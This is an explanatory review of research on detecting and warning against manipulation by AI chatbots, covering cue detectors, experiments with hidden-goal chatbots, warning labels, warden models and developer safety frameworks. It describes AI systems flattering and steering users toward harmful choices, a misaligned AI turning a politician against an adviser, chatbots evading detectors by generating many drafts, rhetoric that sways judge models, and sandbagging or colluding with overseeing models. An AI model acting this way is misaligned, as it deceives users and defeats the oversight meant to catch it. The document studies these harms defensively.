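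Running a second check on everything the first detector flags would reduce false alarms. If the second check were also 90% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would keep about 16 of the 18 correct flags and 10 of the 98 false alarms, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two programs that analyse the same words will often make the same mistakes, so the second check would be more useful if it used different information, such as the sources behind a claim.

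A detector that is too unreliable to warn individuals could still help investigators compare chatbots. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of manipulative messages and 90% of other messages. If 2% of one chatbot's messages and 6% of another's were manipulative, it would flag 11.6% of the first chatbot's messages and 14.8% of the second's. Over 100,000 messages each, chance could not plausibly explain that gap, even though nobody could tell which of the flagged messages were manipulative. Investigators would also have to rule out differences in style, because a warmer tone might cause more false alarms.

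### Whether manipulative cues change minds

Even a detector that found every cue with no false alarms would be a poor guide to danger if the cues had little to do with whether people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the two were related in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues. For another, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus to a campaign, or investing it. They learned only at the end that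 the petitions, campaigns and investments were fictitious.

In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted cues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. If the cues persuaded people, those who talked to the model instructed to manipulate should have changed their minds far more often. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how many people who initially leaned against the promoted side ended up supporting it.

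| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the manipulative version used more than three times as many cues as the other version, but this made no detectable difference. There was also no detectable difference in people's willingness to sign petitions, with 40% agreeing to sign after talking to the manipulative version and 39% after talking to the other. People hardly noticed a difference between the versions, rating the manipulative one 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the other 3.7.

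Health supplements were an important exception, where the instructions to manipulate raised the share who switched from 41% to 55%. The instructions also made some people surer of an investment they already preferred. The health result may be because cues matter more when a persuader has little else to offer. Participants found the AI repetitive and unhelpful on health, and without the instructions it did no better than the cards. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so they could not test whether the cues were responsible.

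People were less likely to move towards the AI's side when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations with individual cues are weak and exploratory, and the cause may run the other way. For example, a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person has already resisted everything else it tried.

*CogManip* seems to contradict these findings. Its manipulation scores had a correlation of −0.89 with a measure of how well the user kept an independent judgement. But the evidence from real people deserves more weight, because the user in *CogManip* was GPT-4o and the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation. Each data point was also an average of 200 conversations, and averaging tends to make correlations much stronger.

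This is a serious problem for detectors that count cues. On policy topics, they would mislead users, who would naturally assume that a conversation with ten flags is more dangerous than one with none. If the 8.8% of replies with cues were spread at random, about 63% of five-reply conversations with the less manipulative version would contain no cue. A perfect cue detector would find nothing in those conversations, yet that version changed almost as many minds as the more manipulative one.

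Developers could try giving more weight to the cues that go with larger changes, but those weights might not hold in other places or subjects. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States, and the results for any one subject did not predict the results for the others well.

Counting cues still makes sense for anyone who objects to the cues themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues consider it a harm to make someone feel guilty in order to steer her, even if she is not swayed. A detector can report that harm accurately, but it should not present the number of flags as a measure of how much a conversation has influenced her.

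### Predicting the change of belief

Since cues are a poor guide to influence, a detector could instead try to estimate how far a conversation has moved someone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with PUPPET, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it for five to ten exchanges. For some people, GPT-4o had a hidden goal that would harm them, such as promoting risky investments. For others, it had a hidden goal meant to benefit them, or no hidden goal. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

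The harmful goals worked. They doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the instructions from several earlier detection projects and had it judge every conversation. Its verdicts had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (−0.02 with the instructions from MentalManip and 0.04 with those from the courtroom detector described earlier). Only an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 did noticeably better, with a correlation of 0.14, which still accounts for only about 2% of the variation. A conversation can contain a lot of manipulative language without changing anyone's beliefs, and the researchers do not consider these detectors failures, since nobody designed them to predict belief.

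Asking for a prediction worked better. Four models read each conversation along with the person's first rating, and predicted the second.

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average size of error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 1.3 too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 2.8 too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 2.1 too high |
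| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 0.1 too low |

The models could therefore predict, to some extent, who would be influenced and in which direction. GPT-4o's predictions were a little too low, and those of Gemini and Llama were too high. Giving the models each person's age, personality and values did not reliably improve their predictions.

The size of the errors is more discouraging. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so a program that always predicted no change would have had the same average error. GPT-4o beat that by less than 1.5 points, and two of the other models did worse. Newer models may improve on this, but only to a limited extent, because some of the drift in people's ratings has no cause visible in a transcript.

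Even a perfect predictor of belief change could not tell manipulation from a helpful correction. To be useful, it would need to be combined with a way to judge whether the change was justified, and the conversation alone may not contain enough information for that.

### What a transcript cannot show

#### Facts that the chatbot left out

To detect that a chatbot has reported six good trials and left out the other 14, software has to check the sources, but it may not need the full record. Suppose eight of the 20 trials had good results, so 12 of the 14 omitted trials were disappointing. Any three of the omitted trials would include at least one disappointing result, and three found at random would include two or more 97% of the time. However, researchers are often slower to publish disappointing trials, and a search cannot find unpublished results. Many political arguments also rely on examples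 and predictions that no register lists.

#### Influence through a trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The AI was right once before, when the politician dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and emergency repairs ended up costing $40 million. Now it mentions, in its usual helpful tone, that the adviser may be disloyal. It also helps bring about a think tank report criticising the adviser's record, a colleague's remark about the adviser's absences, and angry emails from constituents. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

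None of these messages has to contain flattery, threats or urgency, because the politician already has good reasons to believe the AI. Most of what it says is true. If the AI makes 500 statements in a month and one is a lie, the 90% detector will probably flag the lie, but it will also flag about 50 true statements, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. A politician who investigated all of them would lose much of the benefit of the AI, and according to the essay, people who distrust their AI will fall behind those who do not.

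One commenter objected that human advisers are often untrustworthy too, and that democracies have survived technical experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. The commenter thought the danger would come only when decision-makers could no longer follow the issues, even with help from advisers who disagreed. The commenter preferred to call this a temptation to defer rather than persuasion. The author replied that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers and leaves them to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI might summarise nearly everything a politician reads.

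The objection is strong for today's systems. The essay's scenario involves AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, and it is much less plausible without them. But detectors would work poorly even in the commenter's version, because a person who defers to an adviser does not need to be persuaded, and the adviser's messages will look like ordinary advice.

The best protection against a manipulative AI is information that does not come through it. If a politician received six independent reports of an accusation, each twice as likely to appear if the accusation were true, together they would multiply the odds that it was true by 64. If all six repeated a claim from one AI, they would multiply the odds only by two. Software could help by tracing the reports and showing the politician that they had a common source. The essay also suggests having AIs with conflicting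 goals expose each other's lies, and limiting the memory that copies of one AI share so that they cannot easily coordinate. It leaves open whether rival AIs would want to expose each other, or be in a position to.

#### Persuaders that learn to avoid the detector

If anyone can install a detector, the people it is meant to catch can install it too. An operator could reward a chatbot for changing people's beliefs and penalise it whenever the detector flagged a reply. The chatbot would then learn to persuade in ways the detector missed.

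The operator could evade the detector without training the chatbot, by having it write 12 drafts of each reply, much as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did, and sending the most persuasive one that the detector did not flag. If the detector flagged 90% of manipulative drafts and its errors were independent across drafts, at least one of 12 would get through 72% of the time. Drafts of the same reply tend to resemble each other, so the real figure might be lower, but the operator could ask for more drafts. The results on public policy suggest that avoiding the cues would make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive.

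Developers could keep some detectors private, change them often, and limit how many texts one customer can check. These measures would slow down operators trying to evade detection, but they suit detectors used by investigators better than browser extensions, which anyone can download and test. A detector's value also depends on what a chatbot must change to pass it. If replacing "experts agree" with a subtler phrase is enough, the detector has achieved almost nothing. If the chatbot has to stop using guilt and false urgency, users are at least spared those tactics. If it can pass only by reporting disappointing trials along with good ones, training it to pass makes it more honest.

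#### Judges that fall for rhetoric

Most new detectors are language models, which themselves respond to rhetoric. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, showed this with mathematics, where style should not matter. They took problems from six collections, generated solutions with deliberate mistakes, and had 14 models grade them from 0 to 5. Then they added a persuasive sentence to each solution and had the models grade it again. One sentence claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the answer. Others flattered the model, mentioned how much effort the solution had taken, or suggested that the model had approved similar reasoning before.

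All 14 judge models were susceptible. Appeals to the judge's past decisions had the largest effect, adding an average of 3.6% to the score where they worked. The most reliable method in the main comparison was mentioning effort and expressing hope for fair treatment in return, which raised scores in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and problem collection. Appeals to pity worked in only seven. GPT-4o was the least affected, but some of its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much less susceptible. Combining several techniques increased the bias, and warning the judges about it helped only partly.

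These effects are small, since an increase of 3.6% on a score of 3.5 is about an eighth of a point. The original scores are more worrying, because several judges gave the flawed solutions more than 3.5 out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade them. Today's models are far better at mathematics and would probably catch most of the mistakes. Manipulation is harder to judge, because a model can't check its score by redoing a calculation. A company could end each reply by saying that independent reviewers had found it balanced, and a small change in the score might bring a borderline reply below the threshold for a warning.

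Developers can test whether a detector is swayed by a message's claims about its own fairness or expertise by adding such claims to messages whose correct labels they already know. A detector could also judge each message twice, once as written and once without those claims, and warn the user if the verdict changed. Checks that do not depend on the impression a message makes are safer still. For example, a program that looks up a figure in an official table will get the same answer however the chatbot presents it.

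### Comparing what a system tells different people

Some manipulation can be detected only by comparing many conversations. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued against each user's view of basic income. Either side's conversation could have seemed reasonable alone, but a supporter and an opponent who compared theirs would have found that the assistant had told them opposite things. Investigators could make the same comparison by opening accounts with different stated opinions and asking the same questions from each. If the assistant's side were unrelated to the user's, the chance that it would oppose ten out of ten test users would be about one in 1,000.

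This would catch a chatbot that adapts its position to its audience, but it would miss the company in the budget example, which promotes basic income to everyone. To catch that, investigators would need to compare the chatbot's answers with those of other companies' systems, or with the full set of trials. They could also give the chatbot a summary of research in which most trials succeeded and, in a separate conversation, a summary in which most failed. If it argued just as confidently for basic income both times, its conclusion would not depend on the evidence.

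A chatbot could defeat these comparisons if it recognised the test accounts and behaved well only with them. Investigators could make their accounts harder to recognise by copying the habits of real users, or could ask real users to donate their conversations. Donated conversations would show what the chatbot says when nobody is testing it, but they would contain private details like those the woman gave when she asked for help with her budget.

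## Whether warnings protect the people who see them

Even a correct warning is useful only if it changes what the reader believes or does. Judging how much it achieves first requires knowing what happens to people who get no warning.

### People who get no warning

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider problems about either money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might look cheap but need a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

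The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first only tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Outcome | Helpful version | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28% | 61% | 60% |
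| Switched to a harmful option (emotions) | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Switched to the good option (money) | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Switched to the good option (emotions) | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (money) | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (emotions) | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The paper's summary gives 36% instead of 28% for the top left figure, but the gap is large either way. The problems were hypothetical, and people may be more careful when their own money is at stake. Still, most participants did not notice anything wrong. Between 76 and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative version called it helpful.

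In financial decisions, the list of tactics more than doubled the share of people who noticed signs of a motive, but people who saw the list switched to harmful options as often as those who didn't. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment on investment advice in which biased AI recommendations misled even people who would have chosen well on their own.

### Labels that identify the AI

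The simplest warning is a label stating that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so knowing that an AI had written the message did not noticeably reduce its effect.

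*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that AI labels did not reduce persuasion in live conversation either. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 British adults, some of whom saw an AI label on a card beforehand and on a banner throughout. Those who saw the label moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 12.6 for those who did not. This is probably because the label gave them no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

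### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Another group in the same experiment saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card.

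One card halved the effect, which is a substantial gain. But people still moved 6.3 points after reading that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. Some of that movement may be reasonable, since a biased speaker can still supply good evidence. Disclosure may also weaken corrections less than it weakens campaigns. In *Just the Facts*, it did not detectably weaken debunking, though the groups were small.

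Two other disclosures did much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let frequent readers choose an eBook from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and they put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop from 61.2% could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points.

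Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied flattery instead of sales. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08, and their willingness to make amends rose by only 0.06. Both changes could be due to chance. The experiment cannot rule out effects of up to about 0.2, which would still be small.

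The card with the chatbot's instructions may have worked better because it described what the chatbot was about to do. The banner described only what it might do, and people could easily assume that applied to somebody else. The "Sponsored" label was specific, but a sponsored book can still be good. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so readers who ignored the label did not necessarily end up with a worse one.

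A card quoting the company's instruction would probably be the most useful of these warnings for the woman with the budget. But only the company could write it, and a company that wanted to influence her could write a misleading one.

### Naming tactics during the conversation

DISARM, the tool that labels manipulative tactics during a chat, gives much more detailed warnings. Smith and colleagues tested the finished version on 488 Americans. Participants picked an everyday topic they were unsure about and sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, if they asked about managing money, it would nudge them towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants had DISARM.

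After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned these users that it could be manipulative. From then on they had three features:

- A tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used, which could be emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the exact tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.
- Opening a reply also highlighted the wording in which the tactic appeared.
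- A running summary, laid out like a nutrition label, showed what share of the replies had used a tactic and listed the tactics and incentives so far.

People with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points people moved without it. They also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 for people without DISARM.

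These flags came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a detector. Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one incentive, and DISARM displayed that plan. A real user would not have access to it. Smith and colleagues tried to replace the plan with a classifier that read only the conversation, but abandoned the attempt. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, while the classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what nearly perfect flags might achieve.

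It may be too high even for that. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so the warnings may have reduced the amount of manipulation as well as its effect. The opening notice may also have produced most of the benefit without the tags. And because the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, a user who stopped believing anything it said would have resisted as well as one who judged each reply carefully. Smith and colleagues could test this by adding a group that sees the same tags on randomly chosen replies. If those people resisted equally well, the content of the tags would hardly matter.

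#### How people responded to the flags

The researchers sorted 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM into 16 kinds of response. In 40.5% of the messages, people simply carried on, with replies such as "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". In 28.4%, they disputed what the chatbot had said, and in 24.0% they tried to change how it answered, for instance by refusing a suggestion or asking for something more specific. Only 4.6% challenged its motives, and eight messages told it to stop manipulating. These figures probably exaggerate how often people ignored the warnings, because the sample averages about eight messages per person and so seems to include messages sent before the warning appeared.

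People who more often carried on without resisting also tended to move further towards the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28). Arguing back may have protected those who did it more, or they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

### Warnings based only on the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a system that an ordinary user could have. A second language model, the warden, read the conversation but not the first model's instructions or reasoning. After each message, it could privately advise the user but could not block anything.

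Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with help from an AI. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the four decisions, the AI had a hidden aim. It achieved this aim 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was the weaker model. The reduction was smallest for hiring, at 19 points, and could be due to chance.

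This is surprisingly good, given how badly detectors do at labelling borderline messages. One reason may be that a warden only has to make the user look again, even if it names the wrong tactic. In three of these decisions, the relevant facts were already on the user's screen. A person choosing a fund, for example, could go back to its fees and likely returns. The woman with the budget had no list of all 20 trials to check, so the same warning would have helped her less.

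*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a classifier detects manipulation. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that, at ten planned points, flattered them, favoured certain brands or pushed a bad idea. When the dog barked, it displayed the suspected type of manipulation and a question to think about. People could dismiss the warning and carry on.

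In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the classifier caught almost nine of the ten planned manipulations on average, but it also flagged about four of the 18 other replies, so roughly a third of its warnings were false alarms. Even so, people in this group followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without warnings. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those who got them. Each group had only 30 people, so the true reduction across all the choices could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 percentage points.

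### Training people beforehand

Training could help people even in conversations where no detector is running. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave two groups a short lesson on the types of manipulation before the tasks. One of these groups also had to write a manipulative message. Another group got no lesson but had to type a reply to each of the dog's warnings before continuing. Everyone could click on any message they thought was manipulative.

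| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson or warnings | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Lesson and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect on their choices. The lessons came close to significance, and the groups were too small to show that warnings work better than lessons. A 12-point reduction from a brief lesson would be well worth having if a larger study confirmed it.

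Older research on training is mostly about posts and articles. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that exposure to weakened forms of manipulation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique. The training alone did not make people better at judging what was true, presumably because true messages use emotional language too, but they did improve when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

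Warnings probably protect people less well from a manipulative chatbot than from a manipulative post, because the chatbot mixes manipulation with real help and the user is busy with something else. Someone planning a holiday, for example, is unlikely to want to analyse the rhetoric of every restaurant tip.

### Recognising manipulation without resisting it

*Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) uses the term "recognition-behaviour gap" for cases where people know what they are dealing with and are influenced anyway. The banner about flattery is a clear example, since it made people trust the chatbot less but did not make them more willing to apologise.

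Conversely, the people who resisted best in the Watchdog experiment flagged few messages and afterwards reported noticing no more manipulation than anyone else. They may have flagged few simply because they saw no point in marking messages the system had already warned them about. But their answers afterwards suggest that a warning can make someone pause over a choice without leaving them feeling manipulated. Developers who test a warning only by asking whether users noticed manipulation could therefore reject one that works or keep one that doesn't.

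One reason for the gap is that a warning is usually about the speaker, but the listener needs information about the subject. Suppose a detector warns the woman that the chatbot is biased after it has cited the six successful trials. How much she should discount them depends on how many other trials there were, and the warning does not include that number. She may therefore end up believing something close to what the chatbot led her to believe.

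A result from Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment fits this explanation. After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. They then learned which books the chatbot had been promoting and could choose again. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Knowing that the chatbot had an agenda gave them no new information about the book. The AI that corrected false conspiracy claims after a conversation did far better, but it supplied the missing facts.

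Flattery may still influence people after a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warning banners did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and they suggest that this feeling may be what makes flattery work. They cite earlier research in which flattery worked even on people who recognised it as insincere. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

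This suggests that a warning should give users something they can do in response. Smith and colleagues gave users no suggested replies, and users asked the chatbot for another perspective in only 5.5% of messages. A detector could offer a question that the user can send with one click, such as "How many trials have there been, and what did the others find?" If the chatbot didn't answer properly, the user would at least have a reason to look elsewhere.

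### Whether people still accept good advice

A warning system can score well against manipulative chatbots by making people suspicious of everything. The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues is the most useful test of this, because half of its AI advisers were honest. With a warden present, people who had an honest adviser were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision it was helping them towards.

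In hiring, the warden often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In investment, it flagged honest advice about average returns as possibly manipulative, which encouraged cautious people to focus on the worst case. Not all of the drop in acceptance was harmful, though. When the coding assistant had a good reason to ask for a folder, people with a warden often offered specific files instead, which is arguably safer.

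The loss is much smaller than the 35-point reduction in successful manipulation, but honest advice is probably much more common than manipulation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations involve a manipulative adviser and the rest an honest one. At these rates, wardens would prevent about 18 bad decisions (50 × 0.35) and about 82 good ones (950 × 0.086). If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, wardens would do more good than harm only if at least a fifth of advisers were manipulative.

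The two kinds of mistake are often not equally serious. Losing one's savings to a fraud is far worse than missing a slightly better fund. If each prevented mistake mattered five times as much as each lost good decision, the wardens in this example would do about as much good as harm. The 8.6-point figure is also an imprecise estimate from a small study. Still, the calculation suggests using wardens for large or irreversible decisions, or with advisers that users already have reason to doubt, rather than all the time.

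None of the other experiments with live warnings measured this as directly. Smith and colleagues tested only a manipulative chatbot, and the Watchdog's compliance figures cover only the choices that the chatbot was steering. Smith and colleagues did find that participants trusted AI assistants in general less after the experiment, whether or not they had used DISARM, and that the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had. Some of that loss may be healthy, but it would also affect assistants that deserve trust.

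### False reassurance, fatigue and over-reliance

Users may also treat the absence of a warning as a sign that they are safe. At the cue rates Google DeepMind measured, a perfect cue detector would give no warning in about 63% of five-reply conversations with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, and in about 91% of those with one that only had to help. After a conversation without a warning, a user who had thought the two chatbots equally likely should lower her estimate that hers had a hidden goal from 50% to only 41%. Many users would probably lower their estimate much further.

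Warnings can also falsely reassure users when they do appear. Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", with users assuming it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot as long as the tags are visible. They think the tool should encourage users to leave when the manipulation is serious or persistent. Their experiment could not test this, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

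Computer users are known to tire of security warnings and learn to click them away. The Watchdog's classifier flagged about 23% of replies when the chatbot was meant to behave normally. At that rate, someone who received 50 honest replies a day would get about 11 false warnings. Making people respond to each warning may not solve this, since the group that had to type replies did no better than the group that could dismiss the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that varying a warning's appearance slows the decline in attention, and that people ignore warnings less when the warnings don't interrupt a task. For this reason, DISARM interrupts only once. But each of these experiments took place in a single session, so nobody knows how much protection would remain after a month.

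Some users may instead trust the detector too much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw its written explanation. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their answers were no more accurate. A fluent explanation under each flag could likewise make a detector's false alarms as convincing as its correct ones.

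People seem ready to trust such tools. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after a single session, although most had little experience with anything similar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor turned people away from accurate information. Someone might therefore be able to discredit a true message just by getting the detector to flag it.

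## Who would have to act, and whom each defence would miss

Developers decide how persuasive a model is and what rules it follows, while users decide whether to install a detector. How much either group can do depends on where the manipulation comes from. The table compares four sources.

| Source | Less persuasive model | Truth constraint | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that has drifted into flattery | Mostly misses it, because flattery confirms beliefs | Catches false claims but not undeserved approval | Can flag it, but warnings have barely reduced its effect |
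| A business with a hidden sales goal | Works if the developer imposes it on business customers | Leaves one-sided true claims | Works if the user has one |
| A propagandist running a downloaded model | Retraining can undo it | The propagandist can leave it out | Works if readers have one, until the propagandist learns to evade it |
| A misaligned AI | Works if the ability is really gone | Depends on training that may have failed | Weak against an adviser people already trust |

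### Four sources of manipulation

An AI assistant can flatter users without anyone intending it to. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which assistants get the best feedback when they make a compelling case for what the user already thinks and give a feeble version of the other side. A user who rates a policy 80 both before and after such a conversation has a belief shift of zero, so a developer who tested only for persuasive capability would see nothing wrong. A truth constraint does better, because a feeble version of an opponent's argument misrepresents it, but a statement such as "you were right to be angry" can hardly be checked.

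The developer controls the whole system in this case and can stop rewarding the model for pleasing people, but it has a commercial reason not to, because customers like being flattered. Forethought has proposed public tests that would compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, which would give developers something to gain from fixing the problem.

When a chatbot has a hidden sales goal, a business has usually written it into the system prompt, while a separate developer decides which prompts the model will follow. The developer can turn away businesses that want hidden sales goals, as Barnes recommended, or train the model to tell users when a sponsor is paying. Only forbidding lies would achieve much less. In the investment experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal was instructed not to deceive, but it still changed far more minds than one-sided cards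 did.

The user is more exposed if the developer shares in the profits. Barnes imagines free AI companions whose makers charge marketers to have the companions recommend products. No other company is then in a position to protect the user from the seller, which leaves only the law and whatever software the user has installed.

A propagandist can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove any safeguard its developer added. The cost of retraining would not deter a government. Retraining a small model takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and Barnes cites a report that Russia spent $1.25 million a month on the Internet Research Agency's disinformation campaigns during the 2016 American election. The propagandist would also write the system prompt and would have no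 reason to ask for accuracy.

Restrictions on the best commercial models still keep propagandists from using them, which matters if those models are much more persuasive than the downloadable ones. The difference may be small, because developers can train small models to persuade about as well as much larger ones. A detector, by contrast, can examine a post regardless of who wrote it or which model they used.

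The last source is a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developer never intended. Removing its persuasive ability would protect people without relying on its good behaviour, but the developer would have to confirm that the ability was gone. The model could hide it by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging as a subject for research, along with models undermining their safeguards, for instance by colluding with the models that oversee them. A detector built from a copy of the misaligned model might therefore fail to flag its manipulation. Using another company's model as the detector would reduce that risk, though two models with similar training could share the same fault.

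### What developers have committed to

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

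Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A campaign that swung a national election might cause neither. Persuasion also may not count as new, because propaganda is much older than AI, or as impossible to remedy, because people who have changed their minds can change them back. It is more clearly measurable, since researchers have measured it in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

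OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger thezvi quotes this reasoning in the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it entirely unpersuasive. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

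OpenAI now treats the harm from persuasion as remediable, and the evidence partly supports this. The effects of political persuasion mostly fade within months, and a second conversation can correct false beliefs. But remedying the harm depends on people still having an honest source to turn to. If one company's assistant supplied most of what they read, it could renew its influence faster than that influence faded, and the harm might no longer be remediable.

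Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing a model beforehand.

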